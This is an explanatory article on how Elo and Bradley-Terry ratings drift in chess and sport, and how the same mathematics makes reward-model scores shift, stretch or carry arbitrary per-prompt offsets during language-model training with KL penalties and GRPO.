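# Rating drift in chess and sport, and the drift of reward scores during model training

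## How comparisons become ratings and reward scores

Rating drift is a change over the years in what a rating means. A rating is a numerical estimate of a competitor's strength, which a federation or statistician infers from results against other rated competitors. Chess federations have published ratings for more than half a century, and they have since spread to football, tennis, Go and online games. Ratings depend only on who beat whom, so the same quality of play can earn 2500 points in one decade and 2450 in another.

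A similar question comes up in training language models, the programs behind chatbots. Developers often train a language model with a second program, a reward model, which gives each answer a single number for its quality. Reward models usually use the same mathematics as chess ratings. People or other AI systems compare answers in pairs, and a statistical procedure turns the comparisons into scores. The language model's answers change during training, but the reward model usually does not. A score of 3 late in training may then mean something different from a score of 3 at the start, much as a chess rating of 2500 may mean something different now than it did in 1975.

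### Elo's formula

Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist and chess master, devised the best-known rating system for the United States Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960. FIDE, the world federation, followed in 1970. Levanzov (2026) explains the idea behind the system in *The origin and accuracy of ELO rating*. Every player has a true strength that nobody can observe, and their performance in each game is somewhat above or below it. The player with the higher performance wins. Each result is therefore noisy evidence of true strength, and the rating is an estimate based on many results.

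For players A and B with ratings R_A and R_B, the formula in common use today predicts A's score as

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Equal ratings give 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, a lead of 200 gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91, which is odds of ten to one. Only the difference enters, so the zero of the scale is a convention; the American federation simply chose 1500 for its average club player.

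After the game the rating moves by

K × (S − E)

where S is the score A actually made and K, the K-factor, sets how far one result can move a rating. Suppose a player with 1800 points meets one with 2000, and K is 20 for both. The formula gives the weaker player an expected score of 0.24. If she wins, she gains 20 × (1 − 0.24) = 15.2 points and her opponent loses 15.2. A draw brings her 5.2 points and a loss costs her 4.8. If 0.24 is the right forecast, these gains and losses cancel over many games and her rating stays where it is. If she is really stronger than 1800, she scores more than 0.24 on average and her rating climbs until the forecasts fit.

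The choice of K is a compromise. FIDE uses 40 for newcomers until they have played 30 games and for players under 18 with ratings below 2300, 10 for anyone who has once reached 2400, and 20 for most others. A large K lets a rating catch up quickly with an improving junior, but it also lets a few lucky results move the rating a long way. In *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems*, Cortez and Tossounian (2026) analysed this noise in an idealised league where true strengths never change, pairings are random and all players share one K. The ratings settle into a steady fluctuation around the true strengths. For small K, the average error is at most proportional to the square root of K, so cutting K to a quarter roughly halves the error bound. The sum of all ratings in such a league also stays constant, because the winner gains exactly what the loser gives up. Real federations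 use several K-factors, so the sum changes when a newcomer plays a veteran.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Behind the formula stands a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item i has a positive strength p_i, and the probability that i beats j is p_i / (p_i + p_j). An item of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 three times in four. It is convenient to write each strength as p = e^r, because the probability then becomes

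P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j)

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The odds depend only on the difference between the two scores r.

This is Elo's expected score in another unit, leaving draws aside. Elo's formula uses powers of ten and divides the rating difference by 400, while the Bradley-Terry model uses powers of e and has no divisor. The two agree if one unit of r equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 Elo points. A lead of one unit means a 73% chance of winning. Reward models score in units of r, so a chess player can read their scores by converting them to Elo points. A gap of 0.1 between two answers equals 17 Elo points and means a 52.5% chance that a judge will prefer the higher-scoring answer. A gap of 3 equals 521 points and means a 95% chance.

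Elo and Bradley-Terry differ in how they compute the scores. With a complete record of games, a statistician can use all the games at once to find the set of scores that makes the record most probable. Elo's method takes the games one at a time, but its update follows from the same principle. The log-probability of a single result is S ln E + (1 − S) ln(1 − E). Its slope is S − E with respect to A's score r_A, and −(S − E) with respect to B's score. A small step uphill, of size η, adds η(S − E) to A's score and subtracts the same amount from B's, which is Elo's rule with K = 174η. A K-factor of 20 corresponds to a step size of about 0.115.

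*Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) gives this derivation and identifies the procedure as stochastic gradient descent. Each observation moves the current estimate by one step and changes only the ratings of the two players involved. Stochastic gradient descent is also the standard way to train neural networks, and *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) accordingly treats K as a learning rate. Elo himself assumed a normal curve for performances, and *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) shows that his update is not an exact gradient step under that assumption. In practice, the normal and logistic curves hardly differ. Both predict 76% for a 200-point rating difference, and for 400 points the normal curve gives 92% and the logistic curve 91%.

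Because Elo's rule updates ratings one game at a time, the final ratings depend on the order of play. This is a nuisance when the log of results is fixed, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook that covers the ranking of language models, recommends fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the full history where it is available. For a chess federation, the order is useful because players' strength changes over time. A single fit over ten years would give a player one rating for the whole decade, whereas Elo's rule updates her rating as she improves.

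Both methods assume that one number can describe each competitor's strength. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the scores imply that A beats C even more often. No set of scores can reproduce the results of three competitors who beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Statisticians use the term misspecification for cases where no scores yield the true win probabilities, and it is fairly common in real data. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) cites a 2018 study of about 200 chess programs whose results the Bradley-Terry model fits badly. It also points out that later systems such as Glicko, which also tracks how uncertain each rating is, still use a single number for strength.

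### Fitting a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes how OpenAI used the same statistical model in training a language model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to a set of prompts, and trained a language model to imitate those answers. Contractors then ranked four to nine answers from best to worst for each of some 33,000 prompts. Each ranking therefore contained between six and 36 pairwise comparisons, depending on the number of answers.

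The reward model itself is a language model with its last layer removed and replaced by one that puts out a single number. For a prompt x and an answer y it computes a reward score r(x, y). Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss

−ln σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

averaged over all comparisons, where y_c is the answer the judge chose and y_r the one the judge rejected. The expression is the negative log-probability of the judge's verdict under the Bradley-Terry model, so a low loss means that the scores make the recorded verdicts likely.

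If the chosen answer already leads by 2 units, the model gives the verdict a probability of 88%, the loss is 0.13, and the pressure to widen the gap is 1 − 0.88 = 0.12. If the chosen answer trails by half a unit, the probability is only 38%, the loss is 0.97, and the pressure is 0.62. This pressure is Elo's S − E with the judge's verdict in place of the game result, so an upset moves the scores more than an expected result does.

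Chance is harder to explain in verdicts on answers than in chess, because a player has good and bad days but a text doesn't change between readings. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) attributes the chance to differences between judges. Suppose each answer has a fixed true value, and each judge sees it as slightly better or worse than it is because of a personal bias that varies from answer to answer. If the difference between a judge's biases on two answers follows a logistic distribution across the population of judges, then the share of judges who choose the first answer is exactly what the Bradley-Terry formula gives. The logistic shape is an assumption, and a normal distribution would lead to the model that Elo started from. But judges certainly differ, and OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

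### Training against the scores

Once developers have a reward model, they use it to train the language model they want to improve, which is called the policy. One can think of the policy as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the method, describes the training loop. The policy generates an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an optimiser changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring answers less probable. The loop repeats with new batches of prompts for thousands of rounds or more.

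Left to itself, the loop would push the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highest, including text that no judge would like. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. The quantity they maximise is the average of

r(x, y) − β ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy now gives to answer y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a frozen reference copy, normally the policy as it stood before this stage of training. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions, and the whole second term is the KL penalty. If the policy has become twenty times as likely to give a certain answer, the logarithm is 3.0, and with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.3 from its reward. Beta is thus an exchange rate between reward units and distance travelled.

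The optimiser compares an answer's score with a baseline to determine whether to make that answer more probable. PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT, trains an additional network to predict the expected reward, and the answer's advantage is its score minus that prediction. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which uses fewer computing resources. The policy generates a group of answers to the same prompt, 64 in DeepSeek's experiments, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. *DeepSeekMath* argues that this suits reward models well because they are also trained on comparisons between answers to the same question.

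If four answers have scores of 1.0, 2.0, 2.5 and 4.5, the mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 1.27, so the advantages are −1.18, −0.39, 0 and 1.57. The optimiser makes the last answer more probable and the first two less probable. If the scores are instead 2.49, 2.50, 2.50 and 2.51, the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. These scores imply that judges would choose the best answer over the worst only about 50.5% of the time, but dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages about as large as those in the first example. Lambert reports that in 2025 Liu and colleagues proposed dropping this division because it also gives extra weight to prompts on which the answers vary little in correctness. He adds that the drawback of dropping it is less weight on hard prompts where only a few answers succeed.

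For mathematics and programming, developers now often base the reward on a program that checks whether the answer is right, instead of on a reward model, so there is no Bradley-Terry scale. They still use reward models where quality is a matter of judgment, and many training recipes combine the two.

### What corresponds to what

An answer to a prompt can be treated as a chess player, with the reward score as its rating. A whole language model can also be rated this way, as can a checkpoint, which is a version of the policy saved during training. In public arenas, visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models, and the operators use the votes to fit a rating for each model. The InstructGPT experiments included a similar comparison on a small scale. Contractors preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model to those from GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time, which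 is equivalent to a lead of about 300 points in chess ratings.

| | Chess | Reward model | Arena for whole models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor | a player | an answer to one prompt | a language model or checkpoint |
| Game | a game of chess | a human or AI judgment between two answers to that prompt | a judgment between answers from two models |
| Number that results | rating | reward score | rating |
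| Pool | players linked by games | answers in the comparison data | models linked by votes |
| Comparisons per competitor | more with every game | often one; three to eight in OpenAI's rankings | over 26,000 on average in the arena that Sun and colleagues describe |
| Newcomer | needs at least five games for a FIDE rating | gets a score at once, without any comparison | needs votes |
| Correction | follows from further results | waits for new comparisons and a new fit | follows from further votes |

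The reward-model and arena columns are easy to confuse because developers often summarise a checkpoint by the average reward score of its answers, but that average is not a rating of the checkpoint. If a new checkpoint scores one unit higher than the old one on every prompt, it should win 73% of comparisons. If it instead scores four units higher on a quarter of the prompts and the same on the rest, the average gain is still one unit, but the expected win rate is only 62%, because the chance of winning a prompt cannot exceed 100% however large the lead.

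### Where the likeness ends

As the table suggests, a reward score rests on little evidence. Sun and colleagues compare the two uses of the Bradley-Terry model. The arena they describe had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons. In reward modelling, they write, each answer is typically compared with only one other, so N answers come with N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate strengths from random pairings takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 630 comparisons for the arena, which has more than two thousand times that number. For 60,000 answers it is about 660,000 comparisons, but the developer has only 30,000.

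OpenAI's rankings provide more information, but they share a second limitation, which is that every comparison is between answers to the same prompt. Levanzov pictures chess players as points in a network, joined by a line if they have played each other. A player in the United States and one in China may never meet, but a chain of common opponents connects them and puts their ratings on one scale. No such chain connects an answer about cooking to an answer about tax law, so the comparison data form thousands of separate networks, one per prompt.

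Reward scores share a scale because one network computes them all. Elo's update changes only the ratings of the two players. A training step on a reward model changes weights that every score depends on, so a judgment about one answer also shifts the scores of similar texts, on any subject. Statisticians have known this variant of the Bradley-Terry model since the 1970s. Sun and colleagues compare it to a sports analyst rating a new team before its first match, based on its line-up or funding. A reward score for a new answer is a similar forecast. They prove that the error in the predicted preferences shrinks as comparisons accumulate, provided that the true reward is a reasonably smooth function of the text's features and the network is well fitted. They assume that the compared answers come from the language model that is to be trained. In the InstructGPT project, most of the comparisons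 involved answers from policies that imitated the contractors, and only some came from policies already trained against a reward model. The further the policy moves in training, the less its answers resemble the ones that the judges saw.

Chess players also change in strength over time. Juniors improve and veterans decline, and much of the trouble with chess ratings arises because the ratings lag behind these changes. The quality of a given answer is fixed, at least as long as the judges' standards are, but the mix of answers changes during training as the policy stops writing some kinds and starts writing others.

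The most consequential difference is in how errors are corrected. If a chess player's rating is 200 points too high, her expected score against opponents of her true strength is 0.76 per game, but she scores 0.5 on average. With a K-factor of 20, she loses about five points a game at first and just under three once the excess is down to 100, so her rating keeps moving towards her true strength. When a reward model scores an answer too high, the optimiser makes that answer more probable and the policy produces more like it, but no judge looks at any of them. The score stays wrong until somebody collects new comparisons and fits the model again. DeepSeek's researchers noted that an old reward model might no longer be good enough for the current policy. In one version of their method, they kept retraining it on the policy's latest answers, with a tenth of the data taken from earlier rounds.

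## What counts as drift, and which uses of a score it harms

Whether drift matters depends on how the scores have moved and what people use them for. An outdated reward model can go wrong in several ways, some of which don't harm training. Similarly, every rating on a list can be 50 points too high without making the forecasts less accurate.

### Shifts, stretches and changes of order

Suppose a federation knew each player's strength θ on a scale fixed in 1975. Without drift, every player's current rating s would equal θ.

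A shift of the level adds the same amount b to every player's rating, so s = θ + b, where s is the rating and θ is the player's real strength. The shift is called inflation if b is positive and deflation if b is negative. A stretching of the spread also multiplies θ by a number a greater than 1, so s = aθ + b and rating gaps exceed the real ones. If a is between 0 and 1, the scale is compressed. A change of order gives at least one player a lower rating than somebody weaker, which s = aθ + b cannot do for any positive a.

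Three players with true strengths of 2400, 2500 and 2700 illustrate the difference:

| | Anna | Boris | Clara | Forecast for Boris against Anna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True strength | 2400 | 2500 | 2700 | 0.64 |
| Level shifted by 50 points | 2450 | 2550 | 2750 | 0.64 |
| Spread stretched by a factor of 1.5 | 2350 | 2500 | 2800 | 0.70 |
| Order changed | 2520 | 2490 | 2700 | 0.46 |

The shifted list makes the same forecasts as the true one, so no games among these players can reveal the shift. Stretching, however, does affect how well the forecasts match results. If players with a 200-point lead score 0.67 instead of the predicted 0.76, their real lead is only 120 points. On such a scale, 1,000 points represent 600 real ones. FIDE compressed the lower part of its list by the same proportion in 2024. New verdicts can test a reward model in the same way. A response that leads by one unit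 should win 73% of comparisons, and if it wins only 65%, its real lead is 0.6.

### Two senses of inflation

People who complain about rating inflation in chess may mean that more players are rated above 2700 than there used to be. They may also mean that a 2700 player today plays worse than one did in the past. The first complaint is about rank and the second is about skill, and either can be true without the other.

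Suppose 20 players are rated above 2700, and 30 more of that strength join from a country that used to keep its own list. If the newcomers receive accurate ratings, the number above 2700 rises to 50, but a rating of 2700 still means the same quality of play. Now suppose instead that nobody joins and every player becomes 50 points weaker over 20 years. Because they play only one another, their results stay the same on average and their ratings do not change. There are still 20 players above 2700, but a player rated 2700 now plays as a 2650 player used to. Ratings have inflated by 50 points relative to skill, but not relative to rank. If everybody had improved by 50 points, ratings would have deflated by 50 points relative to skill, and this would not be visible in the list either.

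Only a change in the skill sense is drift, because it changes what the number means. With reward scores, the rank sense corresponds to the share of answers that score above, say, 3, and the skill sense to the quality of an answer that scores 3. Developers train the policy to raise the share. If the share grows from 10% to 40%, they cannot tell from that figure alone whether the answers got better or a score of 3 became easier to earn.

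### Why comparisons leave the level open

The hidden 50 points follow from the Bradley-Terry formula. Take two sets of scores, r and r′, that give the same win probability for every pair that has met. The logistic function is strictly increasing, so equal probabilities require equal differences:

r′_i − r′_j = r_i − r_j, and therefore r′_i − r_i = r′_j − r_j

The two sets of scores, r and r′, thus differ by the same amount for i as for j. Chains of comparisons link all the competitors in the pool, so this amount is the same for everyone, and r′ is r plus a single constant. Conversely, adding any constant to all the scores leaves every difference, and so every probability, unchanged, which means that more games cannot narrow the choice of constant.

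This argument assumes that exact scores exist. The condition for this, given in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), is that the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. For example, if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites a further requirement for finite records, that however the pool is split into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. Otherwise the best fit pushes the groups infinitely far apart.

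For a reward model every prompt is a separate pool, so there is one free constant per prompt. If r(x, y) fits the comparisons, then so does

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

where c can be any function of the prompt. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, proves this in one line. The comparison loss contains only the difference r′(x, y_c) − r′(x, y_r), in which c(x) appears once with a plus and once with a minus.

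### Where the constant cancels

Most of the training loop compares answers to the same prompt, so c(x) cancels. The simplest case is choosing the best of several answers to one prompt, where adding 10 to every score doesn't change which answer scores highest.

Group-relative advantages are also safe, because adding c(x) to every score in a group raises the mean by c(x), which subtracting the mean removes, and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on GRPO for recommender systems, proves that any shift and any positive rescaling of a group's rewards leave the normalised advantages unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero.

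Methods without groups rely on a different argument. A basic policy-gradient update is the average of the reward times ∇ ln π(y|x), the direction that makes answer y more probable. The constant contributes

c(x) Σ_y π(y|x) ∇ ln π(y|x) = c(x) ∇ Σ_y π(y|x) = c(x) ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always sum to 1. In a single batch the contribution is not exactly zero, so a large constant makes the updates noisier without biasing them. PPO's prediction network removes most of this noise once it has learned the typical reward for each prompt.

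The policy at which KL-penalized training aims does not depend on c(x) either. Zhao derives the distribution that maximises average reward minus β times the KL divergence:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding c(x) to the reward multiplies every numerator and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β), so the factor cancels. Direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, uses this cancellation. It expresses the reward through the policy's probabilities plus an unknown term β ln Z(x), which disappears when two answers to the same prompt are compared.

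### Where it does not cancel

Errors arise when a score is compared with a fixed number or with a score from another prompt. Suppose a company runs a small language model and passes a question to a larger one whenever the small model's answer scores below 2. If c(x) is −1 for legal questions and +1 for recipes, the company will pay for the larger model on legal questions that the small one answered well, and it will serve poor recipes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single Bradley-Terry score has no probabilistic meaning. For such routing and for safety filters, it recommends adding a calibration step that turns scores into probabilities.

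Filtering training data across prompts has the same weakness. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four scored answers to each. The five highest scores overall include two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth. Adding 1 to every score for the fifth prompt, which no comparison could rule out, would put all four of its answers in the top five, but selecting the best answer to each prompt would still give the same five answers.

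Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured the harm this does in *Poolwise*. They trained small reward models on groups of four answers that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. One version learned both the differences within each group and the group's average rating. Another learned only the differences, which left c(x) free. They then used each model to select the top 30% of answers to 1,123 new prompts. At the larger of two model sizes, the version without averages ranked 76.1% of pairs of answers to the same prompt correctly, against 75.3% for the other version, but the answers it selected had ratings 0.118 points lower. Common benchmarks for reward models measure accuracy within prompts, and a developer who chose between the two versions on that basis would have picked the worse filter.

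The comparisons don't determine c(x), but the constants that a network learns are not arbitrary and seem to be partly useful guesses about quality. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested six published reward models, three of them trained on pairwise preferences. The top 30% by each model's score had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, against 2.83 for a random choice, and subtracting each prompt's average score on reference answers lowered the average rating for all six. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) likewise found that the average reward for a prompt is predictable, and called this "somewhat surprising". The paper suggests that a network trained on many prompts with few answers each may generalise better by using one scale for all of them. Another possible reason is that refusals get low scores whatever the prompt.

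The per-prompt constants affect training again when rewards are normalized over a batch of different prompts. Lambert describes whitening, which rescales rewards to a mean of zero and a variance of one. In such a batch, the total variance is the variance within prompts plus the variance between prompt averages. If answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 1 and the constants have a standard deviation of 3, the whole batch has a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2. Whitening then shrinks the differences between answers to the same prompt to less than a third of their original size.

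When a reward is multiplied by another factor, a shift in all scores can even reverse a preference. Suppose a long answer scores 2, a short one scores 1, and a length penalty halves the long answer's score. Both end up with 1. If both original scores were 2 higher, the results would be 2 and 3, and the short answer would win. If both were 4 lower, the results would be −1 and −3, and the long answer would win because the penalty raises a negative score by halving it.

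In *CodeGrep*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find relevant files in software projects and multiplied its reward by a factor that fell when it made many tool calls. The policy's KL divergence from its starting point reached about 0.31. In a later version, they applied an efficiency factor to the advantage instead, and the divergence stayed at 0.09. The two factors also had different formulas. An arbitrary constant cannot explain the difference, because their reward runs from 0 to 1 and has a natural zero. A Bradley-Terry score does include an arbitrary added constant, so if they had used one, the result would have depended on that constant as well.

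c(x) does not distort a chart of average reward as long as every point covers the same prompts, since the constants then add the same amount to each point. If the developer switches to another set of prompts halfway through, the line can jump even though the policy has not changed. The heights of two lines from different reward models can't be compared either. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) used several reward models to score every possible one-token answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, and the models' scores differed strikingly in scale and range.

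### Stretching and the KL penalty

A uniform stretch multiplies every reward by the same factor a. The training objective becomes

a · r − β · KL = a · ( r − (β/a) · KL )

and the factor outside the brackets does not affect which policy is best. Multiplying the rewards by a is therefore equivalent to dividing beta by a. On a scale where 1,000 points stand for 600 real ones, a is 1.67 and the policy behaves as if the developer had cut beta to 60%.

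A change of scale affects the optimal policy more than it may seem to, because the policy depends exponentially on the reward. With β at 0.1, a real lead of 0.3 multiplies an answer's probability relative to its rival by e^3, or about 20, compared with the reference policy. On the stretched scale, the lead appears as 0.5 and the factor is e^5, or about 148. Compressing the scale keeps the policy closer to the reference policy than the developer intended.

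A uniform factor and a constant for each prompt do damage in different places:

| Use of the score | Adding c(x) | Multiplying all scores by a |
|---|---|---|
| Best of several answers to one prompt | no effect | no effect |
| Optimum of the KL-penalized objective | no effect | same as dividing beta by a |
| Group advantages, divided by the standard deviation | no effect | no effect |
| Group advantages, not divided | no effect | advantages a times as large |
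| Fixed threshold | changes which answers pass | changes which answers pass |
| Top share of answers across prompts | favours some prompts | no effect |
| Normalization over a mixed batch | shrinks differences within prompts | no effect |
| Sum with another reward | no effect | changes the weight of the two |
| Product with another reward | can reverse the order | no effect |
| Chart of average reward | moves with the mix of prompts | exaggerates or understates gains |

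Stretching may also be uneven, distorting one part of the scale a lot and another not at all. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model need only rank answers correctly, since its purpose is to identify good ones. A correct ranking is enough for picking the best of several answers, but KL-penalized training also depends on the gaps between scores. Suppose three answers are equally likely under the reference policy, their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1. The optimal policy gives the best answer 67% of the probability. If the reward model scores that answer 5 instead of 2, the ranking is still correct, but the answer's share rises to 98%.

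### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation σ, which removes any uniform stretch from the advantages. This also hides how large the differences within a group were, as with the four nearly tied answers in the earlier example. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two answers per prompt, only the sign of the difference remains. A lead of 0.01 then counts as much as a lead of 5.

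Dividing the reward by σ, the standard deviation of a prompt's scores, also changes the relative strength of the KL penalty. In the standard form of GRPO, the penalty is a separate term that is not divided by σ. If σ is treated as fixed, dividing the reward by it has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying beta by it. The penalty is then a tenth as strong relative to the reward when σ is 0.1 as when σ is 1. If the policy's answers to a prompt become more alike during training, σ falls and the penalty weakens, although neither the reward model nor beta has changed.

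Noise also has the most effect when the differences within a group are small. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each reward as a true value plus random error. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.3. If the true values in a group have a standard deviation of 1, error accounts for 8% of the variance in the scores. If their standard deviation shrinks to 0.1, error accounts for 90%, and the division still scales the advantages up to their usual size. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the resulting error in the update for a single prompt, and this bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards.

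Scaling a group's advantages up or down cannot change the signal-to-noise ratio within that group. Dividing by σ does harm because it gives groups of noisy near-ties as much weight in the batch as groups with clear differences. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* tested this by omitting the division when training with a Bradley-Terry style reward, and both the quality and the variety of the answers improved. With sparse, noise-free rewards, the division made little difference. The treatment of σ has become one of the main differences between versions of GRPO, and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares GRPO with two well-known variants entirely on that basis.

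### Measured offsets and compressed ranges

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) measured some of these distortions directly. It used a widely used reward model to score the same answers under two versions of each prompt, which differed only in a demographic word. Answers written for the "white" version scored 0.331 higher under that version than under the "black" one. Answers written for the "black" version also scored higher under the "white" one, by 0.153. The average of the two gaps, 0.24 (about 42 Elo points), depends only on the prompt, so it would bias a fixed threshold but would cancel in GRPO. The remaining 0.09 in each direction is a bonus for answers that suit the prompt they were written for. This bonus varies between answers to the same prompt, so GRPO rewards it.

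The most detailed measurements concern video. *RewardVerse* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "scalar drift" for scores that bunch together in a narrow range or shift with the prompt and its wording. In one test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that processes text and video, rated 240 videos from 1 to 5. Its ratings averaged 4.75, 1.10 above the human average, with a standard deviation of only 0.20. In a separate test on 240 pairs of videos, it gave both videos the same score in 182 cases.

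These are prompted ratings on a scale with named end points, so an offset from the human average is an error, whereas in a Bradley-Terry model it would be arbitrary. The measurements also compare videos and prompts at one time, not over a training run. But Tang and colleagues found similar faults in six existing purpose-built video reward models, most of which squeezed their scores into a narrow range or placed them clearly above or below the human ratings.

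Part of the compression came from the way the model reported its ratings. Tang and colleagues computed an average rating from the probabilities the model assigned to the digits 1 to 5, instead of asking it to write a number. Ties almost vanished, and the model chose the better video in about 80% of pairs, but the standard deviation of the ratings rose only to 0.26. Giving the model a list of explicit criteria raised the standard deviation to 0.47. The ratings were still 0.77 too high on average, and the error varied by question. It was +1.68 for pacing and −0.23 for rhythm, with 15 videos for each. A filter that kept every video rated above 4 would have been far more lenient about pacing than about rhythm.

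Tang and colleagues then trained the model to write its own criteria and to match the differences between human ratings. The standard deviation rose from 0.46 to 1.33, and the average error fell from +0.61 to +0.16, even though the training did not target the level. The correlation with human ratings rose from 0.24 to 0.51.

A score's ordering can also improve while its level gets worse. When Tang and colleagues gave explicit criteria to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the correlation between its ratings and human ratings rose from 0.49 to 0.59, but its average rating went from 0.40 below the human average to 0.58 below. A fixed cutoff would have become less accurate, but the lower average would not affect a policy trained on comparisons between videos for the same prompt.

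## Inflation, deflation and stretching in chess and sport

### How points enter and leave a pool

Games between rated players mostly move points from one player to another. The overall level of ratings in the pool therefore depends on how many points players bring when they join and take when they leave, relative to their playing strength at the time.

Ten players are all rated 1400 and play at that strength. An eleventh joins with a rating of 1000, although she is equally strong. She scores half a point per game on average, but the formula predicts 0.09, so she gains points and her opponents lose them. If everyone has the same K-factor, the eleven ratings always total 10 × 1400 + 1000 = 15,000. Because the players are equally strong, their ratings converge on an equal share, about 1364. The newcomer gains 364 points, and the other ten lose 36 each without playing any worse. A newcomer of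 the same strength who entered at 1800 would instead raise the others to about 1436.

An improving junior has the same effect as an underrated newcomer, but over several years. If she enters with a correct rating of 1400 and becomes 400 points stronger, the 400 points she gains come from her opponents. She gives many of them back as she declines if she keeps playing into old age, but if she retires at her peak, they leave the pool with her. A pool in which most players retire stronger than they entered will deflate unless somebody adds points.

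Federations add points by giving juniors a larger K-factor. If the newcomer in the example has a K-factor of 40 and the others have 20, she gains two points for every one that an opponent loses, and the eleven players settle at 1381 instead of 1364. This remedy fails when juniors play each other, as the statistician Jeff Sonas, a consultant to FIDE, points out in his final report on its rating system, *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (Sonas, 2024). Both players then have a K-factor of 40, so one gains what the other loses, even if both have improved a lot since their last tournament. Since 1976, Chess Scotland has used a different rule, which adds points to a junior's rating before calculating the opponent's expected score. If two juniors rated 1000 draw, both gain points, because each has drawn with an opponent who counts as stronger than 1000.

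A high rating floor causes inflation because it admits overrated players. Men once needed at least 2205 points to appear on FIDE's list. Suppose two players of 2150 strength play their first rated events, and one performs at 2250 and the other at 2050. Only the lucky one gets a rating, and he then loses about 100 points to the rest of the pool. The points that a player loses before dropping off the list also stay in the pool. FIDE lowered the men's floor in steps from 1993 and had reached 1000 by the end of 2012, which opened the list to beginners and children.

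Federations sometimes also change the total number of points directly. In 1987 FIDE gave 100 points to almost every woman on its list, as Howard (2026) recounts in *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development*.

Unlike these rating systems, a frozen reward model does not transfer points. Scoring a new answer leaves earlier scores unchanged, even if the new answer is underrated.

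### Favourites who score too little

In the spring of 2023, FIDE asked Sonas to check the health of its ratings. His first proposal, published that July, drew on more than 13 million games. It showed that the average score of players rated 1500 against opponents rated 2100 had risen from 8% to 15%, compared with the 3% that Elo's formula predicts.

Sonas grouped games by the rating difference between the players and compared the favourites' average score with the score in FIDE's table. In the five years to the end of 2023, favourites with a 200-point lead scored 68% instead of the expected 76%. A score of 68% corresponds to a lead of 131 points. A favourite with a K-factor of 20 who played ten such games could expect to lose about 16 rating points.

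Sonas then compared how players of different ratings performed against the same opposition. Against opponents rated about 1400, players rated 1000 scored 19% instead of the expected 8%, equivalent to a performance rating of 1144. Players rated 2000 had a performance rating of only 1731 against the same opponents. The two groups were therefore 1,000 points apart in rating but 587 points apart in performance. The result was nearly the same against opponents rated 1800.

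Players rated between 1500 and 1700 scored less than their ratings predicted against weaker opponents and more than predicted against stronger ones. This is stretching rather than a shift in level, because adding or subtracting points for the whole group could not have corrected both errors.

Bartłomiej Macieja, a Polish grandmaster, objected that juniors are usually better than their ratings and often play higher-rated opponents, while older players tend to be worse than theirs and often play lower-rated ones. Favourites would then score less than their ratings predict even if everyone else's ratings were perfectly spaced. Sonas redid his calculations in response and published them in a supplemental report, *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (Sonas, 2023).

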